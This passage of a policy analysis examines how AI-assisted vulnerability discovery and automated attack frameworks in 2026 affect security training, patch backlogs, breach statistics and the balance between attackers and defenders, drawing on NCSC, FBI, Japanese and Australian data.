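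Beginners can also reach harder material sooner. Nearly half of active newcomers to picoCTF solved at least one hard challenge in 2026, compared with 20% to 26% in most earlier years. Macaulay and colleagues worry about fairness but call this wider access "a genuine good", because AI gets newcomers past problems that would once have made them give up. A junior who starts with attack planning rather than scanning might become an expert in five years instead of ten.

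The most sweeping objection is that AI will replace the experts too. People who start training in 2026 will reach expert level in about 2036. If models keep improving at close to the rate AISI has measured, AI may check its own findings long before any shortage of experts appears. A country that required ten-year apprenticeships would then have trained people for jobs that no longer exist, and much of the loss would fall on the trainees.

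This objection is serious and nobody can rule it out, but it holds only if AI becomes reliable as well as capable, including at noticing when another AI is wrong. Models that share training data and methods may share blind spots. For example, two of Yu and colleagues' testers who worked without AI found a way into the network that nobody with AI managed to use. An organisation also needs someone who can judge whether to trust an AI's claim that it no longer needs checking.

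If firms train experts who turn out to be unnecessary, they waste some money and some people have to change careers, but if they stop training experts who turn out to be necessary, they can't correct the mistake for years. That is a reason to keep some training going even if AI will probably make it unnecessary, though it doesn't justify keeping every entry-level job.

### New ways into the profession

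Supervised validation is the most natural replacement for routine searching, because AI produces so many candidate reports. A trainee would decide whether a reported flaw is real before seeing the AI's verdict, then discuss cases where the two verdicts differ with an expert. This keeps the part of the work that teaches judgement, and the evidence from the trials supports it more than having trainees approve the AI's verdicts.

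Training need not cost much. In the cheapest case of the earlier worked example, AI-assisted staff produced 500 fixes from 1,000 candidates at $140 each. Suppose trainees paid $40 an hour also check 200 of those candidates by hand, spending an hour on each, and an expert paid $100 an hour spends 20 hours reviewing their decisions. This adds $10,000, or $20 per fix, and gives the trainees 200 hours of practice on real reports. A firm competing on price might still refuse to pay 14% more for training that could also benefit its competitors.

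So far, paid validation has gone mostly to established security firms. Anthropic and Trail of Bits publish totals of issues and patches, which don't show whether any beginners took part or what they learned. curl's decision to handle minor reports in public may be more useful to newcomers, who can assess a report themselves and compare their conclusion with the maintainers' without creating extra work for anyone else.

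Writing patches could teach even more, because it requires understanding how the software is supposed to behave. Google's Patch Rewards Program already pays outsiders to do this. But beginners who have AI write their patches may learn as little as the developers who delegated everything, and they would give busy maintainers more to review. A programme for beginners would therefore need to pay mentors as well as trainees, and require trainees to explain each change in their own words.

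If clients won't fund these places, someone else has to. Silicon Continent notes that Singapore refunds up to 90% of wages when firms provide certified training, and suggests that competitors could share training costs through a consortium. A trainee could also agree to work for less after qualifying, as Kellogg Insight mentions, but that puts the risk on the person least able to bear it, especially if AI changes the job in the meantime. Ide suggests subsidies for junior posts with good mentors, and training modeled on medical residencies. Without the mentoring requirement, subsidies could fill weak firms with trainees who learn very little.

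Funders should also measure what trainees can do alone, since their output with AI is a poor guide to their own skill. An employer could mix known flaws and known false alarms into a trainee's queue every few months, switch off the AI, and count how many the trainee gets right.

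## Whether defenders are keeping up with attacks

If the security profession trains too few people now, the shortage of experts will take about a decade to appear, but cheaper attacks have already arrived. In autumn 2026, British officials reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, US agencies warned of automated campaigns, and breach reports in Japan rose about fivefold within weeks. Whether defenders can absorb such attacks depends on how quickly they fix software flaws compared with how quickly attackers exploit them.

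### Fixes that wait for installation

Software makers have queues of flaws to repair, and each organisation that runs the software has its own queue of fixes to install. Suppose a hospital's IT team can test and install 100 security updates a month. It normally receives 90 and installs each within about 30 days. If AI searches raise the number to 150 a month, the backlog grows by 50 a month. After six months it reaches 300, and a new update waits three months to be installed.

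The harm also depends on when attacks begin. In the table, exposure is the time from the first attacks on a flaw to the day the hospital installs the fix. All the numbers are invented.

| Situation | Days until the hospital installs the fix | Days until attacks begin | Days of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal queue, slow attackers | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Normal queue, fast attackers | 30 | 10 | 20 |
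| Backlog of 300, fast attackers | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| Backlog of 300, but this update goes first | 5 | 10 | 0 |

Faster attackers can therefore cause harm even where no backlog exists, and a large backlog can be nearly harmless if the team installs the right updates first. If attackers only ever use 5% of the flaws, just seven or eight of the hospital's 150 monthly updates are urgent, but someone still has to work out which ones. When attacks begin before a fix exists, the team can only limit access to the vulnerable system and watch it for intruders.

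### Records of exploitation and patching

The available records cover different parts of this process. The Mandiant figures below come from M-Trends 2026, the annual report of Google's incident-response firm, as CERT-EU cites it. Pesoli and colleagues give Google's count of zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available.

| Record | Latest figure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
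| New entries in the CVE catalogue of public flaws | About 48,000 in 2025 | Flaws nobody has published, and whether anyone installed the fixes |
| Mean time from a fix to the first known exploitation | −7 days, down from 63 in 2018 | Flaws that nobody exploited, and attacks that nobody noticed |
| Typical patching cycle at large organisations | 30 to 60 days | Small organisations, and urgent fixes outside the normal cycle |
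| Share of Mandiant's investigations that began with an exploit | 32% in 2025 | Victims who did not hire Mandiant |
| Zero-days that Google saw attackers use | 90 in 2025 | Zero-days that nobody detected |

New entries in the CVE catalogue rose from about 29,000 in 2023 to 40,000 in 2024, before the strongest models appeared. Some of that increase came from a change in record-keeping, as the Linux kernel project began to give an identifier to nearly every bug fix. The US National Vulnerability Database, which adds official severity scores and lists of affected products to the entries, fell far behind in early 2024, and thousands of entries lacked these details for months. When scores are missing, an organisation that uses them to decide what to patch first has to assess the flaws itself or wait.

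An average of minus seven days is possible even when most attacks come after the patch, so it doesn't establish CERT-EU's reading that exploitation typically happens before a patch exists. Suppose attackers exploit two flaws 135 days before the fix and eight flaws 25 days after it. The mean is −7 days, yet a team that patched within three weeks would have been in time for eight of the ten, while a team that took 30 days would have been too late for all of them. The average therefore suggests that a monthly routine is too slow for the flaws attackers care about, but not that patching is pointless.

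Exploits have not clearly taken over from other ways of breaking in. Mandiant's figure for exploits was 33% in the previous edition of its report. Verizon's 2025 report, which uses a broader set of breaches, put exploitation at 20%, stolen or misused credentials at 22% and phishing at 16%. Pesoli and colleagues point out that attackers choose among these routes, and that a stolen password is often cheaper than a new exploit. The number of attacks using exploits can also grow while their share stays the same. If exploits cause 320 of 1,000 intrusions one year and 640 of 2,000 the next, the share is 32% in both years. The Mandiant and Verizon figures predate Mythos Preview, so they cannot show what happened in 2026.

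Official advice on patching speed has changed faster than the records have. CERT-EU recommends fixing critical flaws in exposed systems within days. Australia's latest threat report warns that defenders who once had months now have days, "and sometimes only hours", according to Information Age. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December the NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, told IT teams to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, after two OpenAI models had defeated AISI's Zero Energy network.

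Patching within hours instead of weeks takes more staff, even if the number of patches stays the same, because someone qualified has to be on duty at all times. Covering all 168 hours of a week takes more than four full-time employees, before allowing for holidays and illness. A large bank can afford that, but many councils and small firms have fewer than four IT staff in total.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

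The NCSC described its "marked rise" in a November blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). According to Martin, organisations in several sectors had reported attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs let an AI model run hacking tools and were originally meant for red teams. The NCSC named six, of which Artex was attracting the most attention. The frameworks work faster and search more exhaustively than people without such tools, learn from failures at once and cost little to run. But they are noisy, so a defender who is watching can detect them easily, though the NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier.

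ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that attackers were misusing Artex within weeks of its July release as an open-source testing tool, and that it disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. A search of internet data between June and late November found 8,427 exposed Artex control panels, 7,596 of which first appeared after the GitHub removal. Some belonged to researchers and red teams, so the total is not a count of attackers. The timing suggests that removing a popular tool from one website does little to stop its spread once people have copies.

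On 5 December the FBI widened an earlier alert about Artex to cover AI attack frameworks in general. Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that campaigns had targeted government, law enforcement and critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. The tools automate everything from the first scan to data theft, and they combine small configuration mistakes to take control of a system. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

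The FBI named no victims and gave no number of incidents. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that CISA, the US cyber defence agency, said in the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal, state and local bodies and infrastructure operators. Skinner also notes that officials blamed technical faults for most of the widespread outages of American services weeks earlier. Without that explanation, many people might have taken the outages as evidence of an AI attack wave.

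The best figures come from Japan. In *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), the country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, counts the reports it receives from businesses about leaks of personal data through unauthorised access.

| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
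| 1 to 16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

Large breaches also became more common. Twenty-two of the October reports involved more than a million people each, compared with five in September. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) adds that businesses filed only 1,256 reports in the entire previous financial year.

These figures count reports, so the number of separate attacks is probably smaller. When a contractor holds a client's data, both may report the same event. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (Jiji Press, 2026) describes a 13 November attack on KARTE, a customer-data service, that affected about 2,200 companies. If a tenth of those companies filed their own reports, that one attack would add 220 to the total. The October figures may contain similar clusters. The regulator also records each case under the month it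 received the report, which can be later than the month of the attack. However, its table leaves out government bodies and most financial and telecoms companies, so the true total could be higher.

*Double Trouble* (2026), a Nippon.com analysis, attributes many of the Japanese attacks to AI tools. The regulator's table does not record how attackers got in or what tools they used, so it cannot confirm this. The timing fits the British and American warnings, and a fivefold rise within weeks is hard to explain by gradual changes such as ageing equipment or loss of staff.

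Australia's figures are less dramatic because they mostly cover an earlier period. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2025-26* (2026), summarized in Xinhua's *Australian cyber incident responses up 21 pct year-on-year* (2026), covers the year to June 2026. The agency responded to 1,524 incidents, up from 1,253, and the public filed 82,000 cybercrime reports, about the same as the year before. None of the incidents shut down an essential system.

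Some of the Australian increase may come from better detection. The agency sent more than 4,400 warnings of possible attacks, up almost 80%, and these helped victims identify more than 360 incidents (Martin 2026, *Australia’s spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets*). If warnings had helped at the same rate the year before, victims would have identified about 200 incidents that way. The extra 160 would be more than half of the total rise of 271. This estimate is rough because the agency may not have responded to every incident identified through its warnings.

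Australian data suggest that breaches have become larger but not much more frequent. Information Age reports that the privacy regulator received 662 breach notifications in the second half of 2025 and 667 in the first half of 2026, but that the number of breaches affecting at least a million people rose from four to eleven.

### Familiar weaknesses and a smaller margin for error

The NCSC says that none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new, and that good security practice would prevent "nearly everything" it has seen. The FBI's description of small configuration mistakes supports this view, as do the NCSC's own examples, such as a forgotten access key or an unprotected connection between two programs. Such mistakes might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an AI agent can find them in minutes.

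The NCSC can only describe attacks that somebody noticed. Attacks that use the current frameworks are easy to detect, so they are likely to dominate its sample. An attacker who used a strong model to find a new flaw and avoided attention would be much less likely to appear in it. The evidence supports the claim that most of the visible increase came from old weaknesses, but it provides little information about skilled espionage.

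Preventable attacks are also not always easy to prevent. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 accounts, keys and settings, and all but ten are set up correctly. A human intruder with time to check 100 at random has about a 10% chance of finding at least one of the ten. An agent that checks all 10,000 will find them all. The organisation used to be safe most of the time and now it isn't, even though its security practice is as good as before. Following the advice to "do the basics" is therefore much harder, because the basics now have to be almost perfect.

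If the NCSC is right, organisations have a greater shortage of people for routine work than of people who can discover new flaws. Routine work includes keeping a list of every system, installing updates, replacing old keys, closing unused accounts and responding to alarms. System administrators do much of this, and counts of security jobs leave many of them out.

An organisation can have access to excellent tools for finding flaws and still leave something exposed. Martin notes that attackers reportedly used Artex to compromise the European Commission in October. CERT-EU, which helps defend the Commission, had built its own AI system for finding flaws at least six months earlier. One incident with few public details proves little, and CERT-EU may not have tested the system that the attackers entered.

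Routine practice may be a weaker defence against the next generation of tools. The autumn attacks relied largely on cheap open models or illicitly resold access, while the models that defeated Zero Energy are closed. If open models remain four to seven months behind closed ones, as AISI estimated in July, attackers could gain similar abilities between about April and July 2027, without a developer's safeguards. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

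### Who can keep up

Large software companies have the best chance of keeping up with attacks. They control their own code, they can move engineers onto repairs, and some had early access to restricted models. Most other organisations depend on suppliers to fix the software they use and on a small IT team to install the fixes.

| Organisation | What usually slows it down | What could help without more specialists |
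|---|---|---|
| Large software company | Reviewing and releasing many fixes at once | AI-assisted testing and review |
| Hospital | Equipment that must stay in use, some of which needs the manufacturer's approval before an update | Separate networks for medical devices |
| Local government | Many different systems and a small IT team | Security services shared between councils |
| Small firm | Nobody has security as their main job | Automatic updates and software that a supplier runs |
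| Operator of old industrial equipment | The maker no longer issues fixes, or installing them means stopping production | Disconnecting or replacing the equipment |

More staff can't always solve the problem of old equipment. An expert can isolate a machine that no longer receives fixes, but replacing it takes money. The Queenslander's *‘Take action’: alert as cyber outages set to intensify* (2026) reports that legacy technology has been called Australia's biggest cybersecurity weakness, and the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed.

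Large organisations can be breached too. The Japanese organisations that reported possible leaks in late October included Sony Life Insurance, the airline ANA, the game publisher Bandai Namco, and Kyushu University and its hospital. Large organisations have more systems to track and more data worth stealing, and they may also be better at noticing and announcing a breach. Large businesses in the British skills survey were still much more confident about basic security tasks than businesses in general.

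AI may widen this gap by changing which victims are worth an attacker's time. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations that are slow to adopt new technology, argues that a shortage of human labour used to limit the number of attacks and that AI could remove this limit. A skilled criminal once had little reason to spend a week attacking a small clinic that could pay only a modest ransom. If an AI agent can do the work for a few dollars, the clinic becomes worth attacking, even though its security is no worse.

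### What could replace scarce staff

Automatic updates save the most labour. When a browser updates itself, millions of users get the fix without anyone at their organisations scheduling it. But a faulty update can also reach everyone at once. In July 2024 a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at hospitals and airlines. Suppliers can limit the damage by releasing an update to a small share of users first. Automatic updates don't fix forgotten keys or badly configured systems, which were attackers' main way in during the autumn attacks.

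Managed services let many small organisations share a few experts. According to CERT-EU, a provider that filters its clients' internet traffic can deploy a "virtual patch" within hours. This blocks the kind of request that would trigger a flaw, giving the client time to install the real fix. Providers can also automate much of their monitoring. Information Age reports that the security company Arctic Wolf says its AI agents resolve 60% of its customers' investigations without human help. People handle 2% alone and share the remaining 38% with AI, up from 1% a year earlier. The company's figures don't show how many of the automated decisions were correct.

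A shared supplier is also an attractive target. Jiji Press reports that breaches at Japanese providers of cloud services for businesses rose from fewer than 10 a month until the summer to 52 in November, out of 237 breaches in all. KARTE's 2,200 affected clients could have lost data even if their own security was excellent. A client that outsources its defence needs fewer staff but depends more on the supplier, and a small client can rarely check how good the supplier is.

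Constantin reports that the FBI recommends letting software respond first to an intrusion by revoking stolen credentials and isolating systems automatically. Staff would review the decision afterwards, and payments would still need human approval. This would help an organisation with nobody on duty at night, but a false alarm could disconnect a hospital's records system. The NCSC argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can, because a defender's agent can do serious damage with one mistake, while an attacker's agent can fail a thousand times with almost no consequences.

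Liability rules give suppliers a reason to sell safer products. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has the same aim, and the revised EU Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. The directive mainly lets individuals claim compensation, so a company that loses money in a breach gains little from it. Such rules should reduce the number of new flaws over several years, but they do little for equipment already in use. In the short term they also add work, because suppliers have to report flaws and document compliance.

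Together these measures could replace much of the labour of installing updates and watching for intruders. They are less able to replace someone who can decide which of a hospital's systems can safely go offline. Even an organisation that outsources nearly everything needs a person with the knowledge and authority to make that decision.

### Lasting advantage or dangerous transition

The US National Academies expect AI to favour attackers in the near term and possibly defenders later. They argue that defenders could gain the advantage because an organisation has full access to its own systems and code, while an intruder has to discover them from outside. AI could let defenders check for flaws, fix them and watch for attacks continuously instead of testing once a year, and this would work better the more of their own systems they could see. CERT-EU adds that attackers cannot reuse a flaw once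 everyone has fixed it.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites 2019 research by Garfinkel and Dafoe that showed how both predictions can be right. When attackers and defenders both invest more, attackers can gain at first and defenders later. To see why, suppose a system has 200 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find the same share of them. The dangerous flaws are those that attackers have found and the organisation has not fixed.

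| Share of flaws each side finds | Dangerous flaws if the organisation installs every fix | Dangerous flaws if it installs half the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 19 |
| 50% | 50 | 75 |
| 90% | 18 | 99 |

Better vulnerability discovery is at first dangerous for an organisation that installs every fix, but it later becomes helpful because defenders eventually find nearly everything that attackers do. If an organisation installs only half the fixes, the danger keeps growing, and better discovery never helps it catch up because its weakness is installation. The dangerous transition may therefore be permanent for some organisations.

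The calculation is optimistic in some ways. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, so 18 may be too many. The calculation also assumes a fixed stock of flaws, but developers keep adding new ones, and AI now writes much of the new code. If that code contains fewer flaws, the stock will shrink over time. If companies produce far more of it, however, defenders may never reach the last row.

At the end of 2026, the evidence for a dangerous transition is stronger than the evidence for a lasting advantage for defenders. Software makers are fixing flaws at record rates, but attacks still rose, through weaknesses that those fixes don't address. An eventual advantage is still plausible for companies that control their own code and can update quickly, but this is a forecast. The National Academies make it conditional on sustained investment and coordination, and acknowledge that there is no widely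 accepted way to measure how AI changes the balance between attack and defense.

Limits on access to the strongest models could give defenders more time, but the National Academies doubt that the limits would last, because capable models spread through many channels. They compare today to the late 1990s, when companies connected systems to the internet faster than they learned to secure them. Major incidents eventually led to better development methods, reporting rules and cyber insurance. The comparison suggests that defenses can improve again, but many of the earlier improvements came only after serious damage.

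### Why more attacks don't prove that staff shortages cause harm

American security job postings have fallen while attacks have risen, but one trend did not necessarily cause the other. Attacks can rise while the number of defenders stays the same, because attackers' costs fall. Japan's reports increased fivefold in a few weeks, and no country's security workforce changes that fast. A staff shortage might still have made the damage worse, but the trend in attacks cannot show by how much.

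Understaffed organisations may look safer in the data because they detect a smaller share of intrusions. Suppose a well-staffed council suffers 10 intrusions and detects nine, while an understaffed one suffers 20 and detects four. The understaffed council would have less than half as many intrusions in the official count, despite suffering twice as many. Detected incidents may also go unreported. iTnews' *Government entities not reporting cyber incidents to ASD* found that only 35% of Australian federal bodies reported at least half of the incidents they observed in 2024-25 to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD).

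The effect of staffing on breaches is also hard to separate from the effect of money. A poor hospital may have too few security staff, old machines and no budget for a monitoring service. If an attacker breaches one of those machines, another analyst might have prevented it, or might have made no difference because the machine no longer received security fixes. Breaches can also affect staffing, since organisations often hire security staff after a serious attack, which would make larger teams appear to correlate with more breaches.

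Better evidence would come from comparing similar organisations before and after their staffing changed for an unrelated reason. For example, if a national programme gave some councils shared security teams a year before others, researchers could compare how long each group took to install urgent fixes and contain intrusions. Those times would be more useful than attack counts because they depend much more on the defenders than on how many people are attacking.
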